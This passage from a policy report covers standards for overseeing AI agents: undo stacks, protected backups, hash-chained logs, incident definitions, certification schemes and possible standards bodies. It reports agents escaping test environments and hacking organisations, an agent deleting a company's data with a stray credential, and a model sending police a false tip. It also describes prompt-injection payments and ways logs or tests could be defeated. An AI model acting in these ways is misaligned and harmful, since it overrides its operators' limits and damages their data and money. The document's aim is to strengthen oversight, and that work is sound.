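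Casper and Mindermann report that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based group, want undo and rollback mechanisms to be mandatory. They also describe Google Cloud's proposal for "agent undo stacks", which bundle several actions so that people can reverse them together. The accounts agent might enter an invoice, schedule the payment and email the supplier. To reverse the bundle, software would cancel the payment and then remove the invoice, but it couldn't recall the email. The agent should therefore send the email last, once the other steps are certain.

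Staged execution applies the same idea more widely. The agent prepares an action and a separate system carries it out later, so people can cancel it in between. The accounts agent could prepare payments all day for release at five o'clock. With a batch of 40 payments, the company could release one, confirm that it arrived correctly and then release the others. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions is a simple version. A delay is useful only if somebody checks the waiting actions and the agent can't shorten the delay.

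An undo requirement can be precise. In an example from Ng and colleagues, a database write must be reversible within ten minutes, and the harness verifies this by replaying the change against a snapshot.

The agent's memory may need restoring as well. If an agent has saved a fraudster's instruction about a supplier to its memory, restoring the accounts won't remove it, and the agent may repeat the mistake. Casper and Mindermann advise developers to save checkpoints of an agent's memory and to validate new information before the agent stores it.

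### Backups beyond the agent's authority

PocketOS kept its backups on the volume that the agent deleted. A standard should require that no credential an agent could reach can delete or overwrite a backup, or shorten the time the company keeps it. Moving the backups to another volume isn't enough if the agent can find an administrator's key that controls both volumes.

Companies also have to keep backups for longer than they usually take to notice a mistake. If a company keeps daily copies for seven days but takes ten days to notice that the agent has been changing suppliers' account numbers, every copy may contain false numbers. Keeping a few older copies costs little. The company should also practise restoring its backups, since an untested backup may be incomplete.

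### What a useful record contains

Ng and colleagues propose a common format in which each event has a type, a time, a payload (the details) and a hash, a short digital fingerprint computed from data. Their event types include tool calls and results, file changes, commands, human approvals and the model's messages. An investigator would need the payload to be fairly detailed. For the accounts agent, a complete record of one payment would include:

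- the agent's identity, the person it was acting for and any agent that gave it the task
- the versions of the model, the harness and the policy
- the documents the agent had read, including the invoice
- the exact call, with payee, account and amount
- the checker's decision, the rule behind it and the name of any approver
- the bank's response and reference number
- the snapshot or compensating action that could reverse the payment

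Casper and Mindermann also propose that developers record the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. That reasoning can be a useful clue, but they cite research by Anthropic suggesting that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its decision. Ng and colleagues call such text "soft" evidence, as opposed to "hard" evidence, which software can check without trusting the model. A standard should require separate fields for the two. It should also require the harness to write the record, because an agent that kept its own log could leave things out.

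Seven of the 12 systems that Ng and colleagues audited fully documented structured logs, so many vendors already have a starting point.

### How a hash chain reveals changes

Even a small change to the data gives a completely different hash. In the format that Ng and colleagues propose, each entry's hash also covers the previous entry's hash, which links the entries in a chain:

*hᵢ* = *H*(*kᵢ*, *tᵢ*, *pᵢ*, *hᵢ*₋₁).

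Here *k* is the type of event, *t* the time, *p* the payload and *H* the hash function. Ng and colleagues write the formula with the whole entry as an input, but the entry includes its own hash, which the calculation has to leave out.

The following entries use invented four-character hashes. Real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02, manager approves €7,500 | 0000 | 4f1a |
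| 2 | 10:04, agent pays €7,500 | 4f1a | b72c |
| 3 | 10:05, bank confirms the payment | b72c | 09de |

If somebody changes the amount in entry 2 to €750, an auditor's software that recomputes the entry's hash will get e311 instead of b72c, which reveals the change. The forger could also replace b72c with e311, but then entry 3 would fail the same check, because its hash depends on b72c.

A forger could then recompute entry 3, giving it the hash 5a80, and all three entries would agree again. Only someone who had kept a copy of 09de could tell that the log was false. The chain therefore proves little unless the company regularly sends the latest hash to a place that neither the agent nor its administrators control, such as a customer's system. Entries added after the last hash was sent remain unprotected, because someone could delete them and the chain would still look valid.

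Ng and colleagues argue that a hash chain makes forging a log as hard as forging the program that verifies it, but this is true only if the latest hash is out of the forger's reach. In a readiness checklist, SANS, a security training organisation, asks companies whether they could prove that nobody had tampered with their files or could say only that they had found no evidence of tampering. A company without a safe copy of the latest hash can say only that it has found no evidence.

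The hash chain also does not prove that the log is complete or accurate. A hash can reveal that an entry was changed, but not whether it was true when written. If a script pays a supplier without going through the harness, the log has no entry for the payment, and the chain cannot reveal the omission. The company can find such payments by looking for ones that appear on its bank statement but not in the log.

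### Records, privacy and deletion

A log that explains a payment may also contain names, bank details and the text of private emails. Casper and Mindermann cite Google's warning that logs become targets for attackers and need their own protection.

Investigators want detailed records that last for years, but EU data protection law bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it and sometimes requires them to delete it on request. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, but it doesn't require companies to keep every record that long. An agent that only pays invoices probably isn't high-risk under the Act.

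Deleting a name from an entry would break the hash chain. The company can avoid this by storing personal details separately, where it can delete them, and putting only their hash in the chain. But someone could discover a deleted salary by hashing every plausible figure until one matched. The hash should therefore also cover a long random number, which the company stores and deletes with the details.

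After the deletion, an auditor can still see that a manager approved a payment, but not who received it. This loss matters if a fraud is discovered later, so a standard would have to set a minimum period for keeping the details. A year would at least cover most annual audits.

### Who has to build what

In the companion report, Casper and Mindermann divide this work among the companies involved. Three of their ten principles bear directly on stopping, undoing and recording:

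| | Auditability | Runtime assurance | Interruptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | People can reconstruct what the agent did | The agent still behaves as it did when the company approved it | People can halt the agent and reverse its actions |
| Agent's developer | Builds the logs and a view of them for users | Protects the agent's memory and saves checkpoints | Builds stop controls outside the model's reasoning |
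| Company using the agent | Protects the logs and sets up alerts | Isolates sessions and decides what the agent may remember | Decides when to intervene |
| Shared | Whoever coordinates several agents keeps their records connected | Monitoring doesn't rely on the agent's own reports | Whoever controls the agent's environment reverses the effects |

Interruptibility is the easiest of these to test, because a tester can press the stop button and count the calls the agent makes afterward. An auditor can test auditability by trying to reconstruct an old payment from the records. Runtime assurance is harder to test, because somebody has to decide how much an agent can change before its original approval no longer counts. Casper and Mindermann leave that threshold to the company using the agent. A new model or tool is an obvious reason to test again, but an agent that accumulates memories over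 several months may change without either. Tencent Cloud avoids this problem by clearing an agent's memory after every session, but this also erases useful facts about each supplier.

Regulators already agree on some of these requirements. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a stop button or similar, and override or reverse its output. A Chinese framework calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for highly autonomous systems.

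The division of responsibility is least clear for undoing actions. Casper and Mindermann say that responsibility for reversing an agent's effects may fall on the company using the agent, the platform provider or both. After the PocketOS deletion, holding both responsible would not have settled what each had to do. A standard could make the company that stores the data responsible for being able to restore it, and the company using the agent responsible for noticing the damage in time.

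### The October 2026 incident practices

The agencies issued their practices after a summer in which, as Johnson reports, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others said that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. The ten practices are voluntary. NIST, NSA and CISA group them into five stages:

1. **Prepare:** build technical controls and get staff ready, including through drills.
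2. **Detect:** monitor for unexpected activity, and check that the monitors work and are secure.
3. **Respond:** collect and analyse evidence, and shut down unwanted activity.
4. **Recover:** verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work.
5. **Report:** coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

The summary in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) describes the third stage as collecting evidence and then shutting the activity down. A company shouldn't treat that order as fixed while an agent is still sending money to a fraudster. If the harness records everything as it happens, most of the evidence will already exist when someone stops the agent.

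The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. A control incident doesn't have to affect anyone outside the organisation. A near-miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but didn't become one.

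The unrequested subscription renewal in OpenAI's example would probably count as an incident if the sum were significant, since the agencies mention unauthorised financial transactions. A payment caused by a fraudster's hidden text would not count, because the agencies treat prompt injection as an instruction. Such an attack would normally fall under NIST's older definition of a cybersecurity incident instead. But an accounts department that discovers missing money may need days to find out whether the agent misjudged something or followed planted text. A standard for agents in ordinary use should therefore require reports based on what happened and let investigators determine the cause later.

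The agencies' descriptions also differ. In its announcement, NSA (2026) describes control incidents as significant actions with real-world effects outside the user's intent. That wording seems to include a payment caused by prompt injection and to exclude an agent that broke its limits inside a sealed test. Two companies could report different numbers of incidents only because they followed different descriptions.

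The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies say only that the practices "may also apply" to companies that deploy such agents, but NSA urges every organisation that uses AI to adopt them. Much of the content, including least privilege, drills and a severity scale for incidents, would suit a company with an accounts agent. The scale would be particularly useful for near-misses, because serious cases would be hard to find if the company reported every refused payment.

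### When someone else's agent causes the harm

NIST, NSA and CISA tell organisations to create channels through which outsiders can report incidents and supply information, and one of the agencies' ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties. But Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the practices for leaving victims dangerously exposed.

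Parnes still has a point. A company with damaged systems may not know that an agent caused the damage, let alone whose agent it was, so a reporting channel is of little use to it. The practices are also voluntary, so the company can't use them to insist on answers. SANS asks companies whether their own plans cover a breach caused by a supplier's internal test, including "who to call, what to request, and what you owe customers". Such planning is sensible, but it leaves most of the work to the victim.

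Compulsory reporting has a similar weakness. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (July 2026) described a coming US rule that gives critical infrastructure operators 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident to the government. If an outside AI agent damaged a power company's systems, the power company would have to report it, even though the agent's operator would know much more about what the agent had done.

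A standard could require the agent's operator to tell affected parties about an incident within a fixed time, keep the relevant records and share the parts that concern them. Storing personal details outside the hash chain would make sharing easier, because the operator could hand over the chain without revealing other customers' data. The standard would still have to define who counts as the operator when one company makes the model, another builds the agent and a third uses it. NIST's report on its May workshop on AI incidents lists clarifying those responsibilities as future work.

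## How compliance could be tested and certified

A rule that the harness must refuse any payment above €5,000 is of little use to buyers who can't tell whether a product follows it. They can get evidence from conformance tests, adversarial tests and audits, and each misses failures that the others can find.

### What each kind of evidence misses

In a conformance test, a tester gives the checker a proposed action and compares its verdict with the one the standard specifies. For the €5,000 limit, the tester might try €4,999.99, €5,000, €5,000.01 and a payment with no amount. Tuan and Sanyal (2026) generate such cases automatically in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*. Each regulation yields at least one case where the agent should apply it correctly and one violation the agent should reject, plus cases on either side of any numerical threshold. A rule-based checker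 gives the same answer to the same input, so one trial of each case is usually enough. The EBL-Core tests mostly work this way.

Conformance tests check whether a system follows a given set of rules, but those rules may be incomplete. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts an incident in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. It reached a page about an unsolved killing and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, which a spam filter caught. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms in general. A checker that enforced all those rules could have passed its conformance tests and still allowed the tip.

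In an adversarial test, people or software attack the whole system. They might hide instructions in an invoice, leave an access token with broad permissions in a stray file or split a payment into instalments, then see whether money moves. Unlike a conformance test, this can reveal a route around the checker. But testers find only the weaknesses they look for, and they may test the vendor's installation, while a customer connects the agent to different tools.

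An audit of operation examines what happened in normal use. An auditor might take 50 payments from the past six months and check that each had the required approval. Audits find problems that appear after testing ends, but a sample of 50 will probably miss a rare failure. And if nobody attacked the agent in those six months, its clean record is weak evidence of how well it would resist an attack.

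| Failure | Conformance test | Adversarial test | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checker allows €5,000.01 | Finds it | May find it | Finds it only if such a payment is in the sample |
| The agent can reach a powerful token | Misses it | Finds it if testers search the customer's files | Finds it if the auditor tests what each token can do |
| An employee switches off approvals in month four | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it afterwards |
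| A real supplier bills for goods it never delivered | Misses it | Shows that the money goes out | May find it if the auditor checks deliveries |

### SOC 2

Companies that buy business software usually ask the vendor for a SOC 2 report, the best-known audit of this kind. A licensed accountant examines whether the vendor's controls are suitably designed and work effectively, as the Journal of Accountancy (2026) explains. The report can cover security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and whether the system processes data correctly. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also assesses how they worked over a period, often six to twelve months, so it is much more useful to a buyer.

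As of August 2026, SOC 2 had no criteria specific to AI. A SOC 2 report might confirm that a vendor promptly removes former employees' access, but it need not show whether hidden text in an invoice can make an AI agent redirect a payment.

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), which writes the SOC 2 criteria, has since proposed a revision. According to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026), the draft adds "points of focus" on subjects including prompt manipulation, data poisoning, model monitoring and the risks of automated decisions. Points of focus help an auditor interpret a criterion but are not separate requirements, so a vendor might pass without addressing every one. The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027, and the new criteria would apply to audits that start on or after 31 December 2027. Vendors may adopt them early, but most buyers probably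 won't see reports based on them before 2028.

The AICPA is also revising its criteria for describing the audited system, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026). For agents, this could matter as much as the other revision, because if the description leaves out the agent's tools, a buyer can't tell whether the auditor looked at them.

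### How AIUC-1 works

AIUC-1 is a certification scheme written specifically for agents. The startup behind it, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, as reported by Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*

The standard has 51 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Stan (2026), in *Lovable’s answer to enterprise AI risk is an insurance policy from Lloyd’s*, reports that each requirement needs a written policy, a technical control, an operating process and quarterly attacks by outside testers. To prevent unauthorised payments, for example, a vendor might write down which payments its agent may make, have the harness block all others and assign someone to review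 the blocked payments.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of AIUC-1's requirements on safety and society, which call for more judgment than the others.

AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificates, while an outside auditor collects evidence and writes the report, according to Schellman (2026). Schellman, which became the first authorised auditor in February, says the tests include thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers an audit of operational controls. Sensiba, an accounting firm, first received provisional accreditation while it completed a witness audit, in which the accrediting body observes the auditor at work. It announced full accreditation in November (Sensiba, 2026). A certificate lasts 12 months, and the technical tests take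 place at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from the certified vendor Fin.

AIUC-1 combines adversarial tests with audits. It offers less for conformance testing, because it doesn't define exactly how a checker must respond to a particular payment.

AIUC also revises the standard every quarter. The July 2026 revision added requirements for coding agents, and the next was due on 15 October. Lovable, whose product builds software from users' descriptions, announced its certification in August. BlackLine, which sells financial software, followed in November (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). A buyer comparing the two should ask which version of the standard each company met.

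KPMG (2026) announced in August that it was the first of the four largest accounting firms to have a certified agent. It named Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable as other certified companies. Testers who attacked Cursor's agent only on a clean installation would not have found the stray token involved in the PocketOS deletion, so a buyer should ask whether the tests included stray credentials.

### Combining the two

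In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering, which they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The offering combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026).

The combination makes sense because AIUC-1 leaves most ordinary security to other standards. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry group, compared AIUC-1 with its own catalogue of 247 controls for AI. AIUC-1 fully covered 70, partly covered 73 and did not cover 104, of which AIUC had deliberately left 97 to ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2. A vendor with only an AIUC-1 certificate might therefore have tested its agent thoroughly but still manage its employees' passwords badly. The Alliance helped develop AIUC-1, so its "high" rating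 for the standard is not neutral, but the count is still informative.

The joint offering also supports the case for extending existing standards. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, praises AIUC-1 for adding to what companies already do instead of replacing it.

### Objections to AIUC-1

Zeltser, a security executive, treats an AIUC-1 report as useful evidence but has three objections to how the scheme works.

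AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what to certify, including which tools and data flows. A vendor could certify a product that reads invoices and then sell a version that also pays them. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to be wary of a report that refers only to "the agent".

The vendor also chooses its auditor. Auditors want repeat business and may lose a client if they ask awkward questions. SOC 2 already has this problem, and both Zeltser and the *Journal of Accountancy* criticise promises of "fast and easy" SOC reports. Vendors choose their ISO auditors too, but outside organisations accredit the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. AIUC accredits the auditors for its own standard.

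Zeltser's main concern is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. AIUC's staff also help clients find and fix gaps before certification, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Zeltser compares the arrangement with credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that rate them. Inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

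AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money when certified agents failed. This is a good argument as far as it goes. A rating agency didn't have to repay investors when a bond it had rated highly failed, whereas an insurer has to pay claims. But the size of the incentive depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. Roughly, a lax test costs it

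*C* = *q* × *s* × Δ*p* × *L*,

where *q* is the share of certified agents it insures, *s* is its share of each loss, Δ*p* is the extra chance of a loss because of the lax test, and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose AIUC insured a quarter of certified agents, bore 20% of each loss and passed an agent with an extra 1% chance of losing €1 million. The expected cost would be

0.25 × 0.2 × 0.01 × €1,000,000 = €500.

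If AIUC insured every certified agent and bore the whole loss, the cost would be €10,000. This figure is invented, but it illustrates why selling insurance may not give AIUC enough reason to be careful. The certificate fee arrives immediately, while a claim may come years later or never. The risk that a scandal would damage its reputation probably gives AIUC another reason to be careful.

Certification may not automatically come with insurance. Stan reports that customers who use a certified agent are insured through the Lloyd's of London insurance market. But Drata's *New Framework Support* (2026) says only that AIUC-1 "can be paired with" insurance, and Zeltser similarly says that certification enables insurance. If other insurers at Lloyd's take most of the risk, AIUC may bear only a small share of a loss, but those insurers then have a reason to examine AIUC's tests.

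Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, suggests asking vendors who insures their agents and what the policy excludes. A buyer of the accounts agent should find out whether the policy covers a payment that the agent was permitted to make but nobody wanted, and whether it still pays out if the customer set the permissions too broadly.

The joint offering with the AICPA adds an established professional body, but it doesn't by itself separate AIUC's roles. Publishing the number of tests, failures and repeat attempts behind each certificate would help even if AIUC kept all of those roles.

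### What 900 clean tests would prove

KPMG says its agent, aIQ Capture, underwent more than 900 technical tests, but doesn't give the number of failures. Suppose there were 900 tests and no failures. If the agent fails each independent test with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

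(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If an agent passes all 900 tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/900, or one in 300. The true rate may be much lower. At one failure in 300, an accounts agent handling 300 invoices a day would make about one mistake a day. A single failure in the 900 tests would raise the bound to about one in 190.

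A standard could base the number of tests on the highest failure rate it allows. If a person reviews every payment, one failure in 100 might be tolerable, and showing that would take 300 tests without a failure. An agent that pays without review might need to show fewer than one failure in 10,000, which would take 30,000 such tests. Tuan and Sanyal similarly require more tests and a higher pass mark for agents with more autonomy.

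The total number of tests can also mislead if the tests cover different risks. KPMG's included tests for hallucinations, unsafe content and prompt injection. If 150 of the 900 had been for prompt injection, the bound for that risk would be one in 50.

Tests also aren't always independent. If testers write 90 attacks with ten wordings each, they have 900 tests, but an agent that resists one wording will often resist the other nine. In the worst case, the testers learn no more than they would from 90 tests, and the bound is about one in 30.

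Failures can also cluster in one kind of case. Tuan and Sanyal describe a trial in which an agent screened new customers for a Vietnamese bank. The agent handled 27 applications correctly but missed two matches with a UN sanctions list, because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. More tests with English names would not have revealed the fault.

Writing tests from a formal description of the relevant rules helps somewhat. In a comparison that used 1,800 generated scenarios, Tuan and Sanyal's method covered 48.3% of 125 regulatory requirements, while the common method of inventing different types of user covered 33.1%. But their method was not clearly better than simply asking a language model to write tests.

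Repeat attempts weaken the result further. An agent that fails one time in 300 has a 5% chance of passing 900 tests without a failure. If the vendor can take the full 900-test set ten times and report only the best result, the chance of at least one clean run rises to 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Fixing a fault and testing again is reasonable, but the retest should use new cases, since the vendor may have fixed only the ones that failed.

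### Attackers and model updates

The 3/*n* rule assumes that future inputs resemble the tests. Ordinary invoices may resemble them, but a fraudster searches for inputs that make the agent fail. If one in 300 attacks of a certain type succeeds, a fraudster who makes 900 independent attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. The fraudster can then send the successful text to every company that uses the same agent, where it may work almost every time.

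A certificate should state the most money an attack could cost, based on the payment caps that the conformance tests have confirmed. If no attack succeeds during adversarial testing, the certificate should not present that result as the chance that a real attack will fail.

Model updates create a different problem, because the bound applies only to the version tested. A new model may resist old attacks better but misuse a tool that the previous one handled correctly. If tests are quarterly, a vendor that changes its model the day after a test could run the new one untested for almost three months, during which an agent making 100 payments a day would make about 9,000 payments.

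### When to test again

The date on a certificate is a poor guide to whether it still applies. Tuan and Sanyal propose a certificate that software can verify, which applies to one version of an agent and gives a verdict of approved, conditional or rejected. A standard could add fingerprints of the model, harness, policy and tools to the certificate, so that a customer's software could detect when any of them changed.

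Repeating the full certification after every change would be slow and expensive, and most changes affect only part of the evidence. A standard could match the tests to the change:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New or updated model | Adversarial tests |
| New version of the checker | Conformance tests, and attempts to bypass it |
| New tool, credential or connection | A search for new routes, and both kinds of test |
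| Higher limits or fewer approvals | Conformance tests of the new limits, and more adversarial tests |
| Newly discovered attack | That attack and its close variants |
| Serious incident or near-miss | An audit of the controls that failed, and tests that recreate the event |
| No important change for a year | The full audit |

The certificate could follow the aviation standard F3269 and cover the checker separately from the whole agent. Replacing the model would then suspend only the part covering the whole agent, until the agent passed its tests again.

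Small changes are harder to classify. Rewording one line of an agent's instructions can alter its behaviour, but vendors may do this every week. They could run a few hundred automated tests before each release and call in an outside tester if the results got worse. The outside tester should keep some tests secret so that the vendor can't gradually adjust the agent to pass them.

Until certificates work like this, Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results as well, since the AIUC-1 certificate reflects only the annual audit. They should also check that the vendor has not changed the model since then.

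The vendor can't test changes that its customers make. A company might buy a certified accounts agent and connect it to a second bank the next day. The agent could then fall out of compliance, as shops do with PCI DSS between assessments. The vendor could supply its conformance tests with the product, so that the customer could run them on its own installation with harmless test payments and see whether the checker still blocked payments over the limit at both banks. The customer would still have to search its own files for stray credentials.

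## Which bodies could own the standard and what would give it force

The owner of the standard has to maintain the tests behind a certificate, add new attacks to them and settle disputes about what the requirements mean. It needs the technical knowledge to do this and enough speed to keep up with agents. It should be open to outsiders and independent of the vendors whose products the standard covers. It also needs a way to get companies to adopt the standard. No existing body does well on all five counts. Those with the most influence over governments and buyers tend to be slow, and the fastest mostly depend on vendors.

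### NIST and CAISSI

NIST has experience with both controls and tests, since it wrote SP 800-53 and accredits testing laboratories. Its speed varies. NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* in October 2026, about three months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. The document refers throughout to controls in NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework, which probably saved time. But NIST had not published the overlays for agents 14 months after proposing them. On agent identity, it has published a concept paper and blog posts, including Booth's, but no requirements that a tester could check.

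Anyone can comment on NIST's drafts, its publications are free, and it doesn't rely on vendors for money. But it isn't neutral between countries. NIST says CAISI's duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and ensuring "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". A French bank might hesitate to adopt a standard from an office with that mandate. CAISI is also industry's main contact in the US government and tests companies' models under voluntary agreements, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with those companies.

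NIST may not want to own a full standard. It describes its role in the AI Agent Standards Initiative as producing voluntary guidelines that inform industry-led standards. This fits a 1995 US law that directs federal agencies to use standards from private consensus bodies where practical, instead of writing their own.

### ISO, IEC and the ITU

ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, write information-technology standards through a joint committee, JTC 1. Its subcommittee SC 42 covers AI and wrote ISO/IEC 42001, while SC 27 covers information security and wrote ISO/IEC 27001. The voting members are national standards bodies.

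Several SC 42 projects would be useful for agents, although none is mainly about controlling their actions:

- Logging. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) approved a clearer scope for ISO/IEC 24970, which will set requirements for an information model for recording events in AI systems. It could give different vendors' payment records a common structure.
- Human oversight. ISO/IEC 25880 will specify how organisations should arrange for people and AI systems to work together. ISO lists it as a registered project with a working-group draft.
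- Testing. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) announced a proposal for ISO/IEC 42119-8, which would standardise methods of testing generative AI, including simulated attacks.

The closest match to execution safety is a proposal called "Managing Agent Trustworthiness", which ISO (2026) included in its list of new work for August. It unexpectedly belongs to the committee on distributed ledgers, the technology behind cryptocurrencies. The proposal is on a 36-month track, so even if the work stays on schedule, companies probably won't have the standard before the second half of 2029.

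That is at the slow end of the normal range. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the usual time from proposal to publication at 18 to 36 months and concludes that such procedures can't keep pace with agents. Even an SC 42 document that only classifies AI methods needed a nine-month extension, to April 2027.

SC 42 is fairly open for an international committee. TechNode Global reported that the committee's April 2026 meeting in Singapore would bring together more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts. But a small firm has to work through its national body and usually has to buy the finished standard. Voting by country prevents one vendor from outvoting everyone else, though vendors employ many of the experts who write the drafts. ISO's great advantage is that buyers around the world already ask for its certificates and accredited auditors already check them.

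The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has started its own work, including a project on threats to agents, arguing that existing AI security standards don't yet give comprehensive guidance for them. Its *LS on the SG17 Agentic AI security and trust standardization programme* (2026), a formal letter from its security group to SC 27 and SC 42, also invites both committees to a new group on trust and identity for people and agents. At least four international committees now have a claim to part of the subject, so some duplication is likely.

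### CEN-CENELEC and ETSI

CEN and CENELEC are European counterparts of ISO and IEC. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, is writing the standards that support the EU's AI Act, including ones on risk management, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. These will apply to some agents, although some of the drafts will probably contain little about them.

JTC 21 also shows how speed can conflict with openness. In October 2025, with the work running late, CEN and CENELEC let small groups finish the most delayed drafts and allowed publication without a separate final vote. This saves months, but it leaves consumer groups and small firms fewer chances to object.

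JTC 21 can reuse international work. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, SC 42 re-established a group in 2023 to cooperate with JTC 21 under the Vienna Agreement. The agreement lets ISO and CEN develop one text and publish it as both an international and a European standard. An agent standard could take that route if SC 42 had one.

ETSI, which began as Europe's telecommunications standards body, has moved faster on AI security. In early 2026 it published EN 304 223, a set of baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. One requirement limits an AI system's permissions on other systems to those it needs to function. This is the principle of least privilege, and it applies to agents even though the requirement doesn't mention them. Companies can join ETSI directly, which brings in technical expertise but gives vendors more influence than they have in a body where only countries vote.

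### The IETF and the OpenID Foundation

Both bodies write technical specifications. The IETF has no membership, so people take part as individuals, mostly on public mailing lists. Its working groups look for rough consensus instead of counting votes, and its documents are free. Employers still pay many participants, so a large company can afford to send more people.

The IETF already owns several pieces an agent standard would need, including Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession for protecting tokens and the unfinished Transaction Tokens for delegation between agents. But the IETF is slow. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession went from a first draft in 2019 to a final specification in 2023. Companies can build products from a draft if they accept that it may change.

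The OpenID Foundation maintains OpenID Connect, which many websites use to let people sign in with an account from another company. It has a community group on identity for AI, but two of its other projects are more directly useful for execution controls. AuthZEN specifies how a policy enforcement point queries a policy decision point about whether an action is allowed, so a company could buy the two from different vendors. The Shared Signals Framework lets one service notify others when a credential is revoked or a session ends, which would help when a company stops an agent that has access to a dozen services.

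The Foundation also has a test suite that lets vendors test their own products and publish the results. Self-testing is cheaper than an outside audit and works well for formats, because anybody can repeat the test. It would be much less useful for detecting whether a customer had left a powerful token in a stray file.

Neither body would be a natural choice to set rules about backups or about who approves a contract, because their strength is making products work together.

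### The Linux Foundation, OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance

The Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, set up the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. The new foundation hosts the Model Context Protocol, software from the payments company Block, and a format from OpenAI for giving instructions to coding agents. Its largest members, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, sit on its governing board, while each project makes its own technical decisions.

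The Model Context Protocol develops quickly, with four dated versions between November 2024 and November 2025. Because it is widely used, a new security requirement in it could quickly reach many products. But according to its documentation, the protocol can't enforce its security principles, such as getting a user's consent before running a tool, and leaves enforcement to whoever builds the harness. The companies on the board also sell the products that a safety standard would restrict, so they might agree on a format for approvals much more readily than on a rule that made their agents less convenient.

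OWASP, a non-profit with many volunteers, is best known for lists of common software weaknesses. Its list for agents, published in December 2025, includes hijacked goals, misused tools and abused privileges. Anyone can contribute, and the work is free to read. The list is a good source of attacks for testers, but an agent can't pass or fail a list of risks. OWASP's work can gain force when other organizations' rules refer to it. Earlier versions of PCI DSS, for example, referred programmers to OWASP's guidance.

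The Cloud Security Alliance is a plausible owner of an agent catalogue because it already has a catalogue of AI controls and a public registry where vendors post their own assessments or the results of outside audits. But it relies partly on corporate members, and because it helped develop AIUC-1, it is not fully neutral between rival schemes.

### Single companies

Microsoft can revise its Agent Control Specification as soon as its engineers find a problem, and AIUC revises AIUC-1 every quarter. Both can make changes faster than any committee. But a rival that builds its products around Microsoft's format has to trust Microsoft not to abandon it or change it in ways that favour Microsoft's own software. AIUC has a different problem, because it writes the standard and also profits from certificates and insurance.

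A company can reduce these worries by giving its specification away, as Anthropic did with the Model Context Protocol. However, the company has usually made the main design decisions before the transfer, so outsiders gain control over future versions but have little say in the first.

The ratings below are rough judgments about each body's suitability for this particular job.

| Body | Competence | Speed | Openness | Independence from vendors | Power over adoption |
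|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST and CAISSI | High on controls | Mixed | High | High | Strong in the US government |
| ISO/IEC | High on management, less on agents | Slow | Medium | Medium | Strong in contracts |
| CEN-CENELEC | Medium | Slow | Medium | Medium | Strong under EU law |
| ETSI | High on security | Medium | Medium | Fairly low | Medium |
| IETF | High on protocols | Slow to finish | Very high | Medium | Strong if products must connect |
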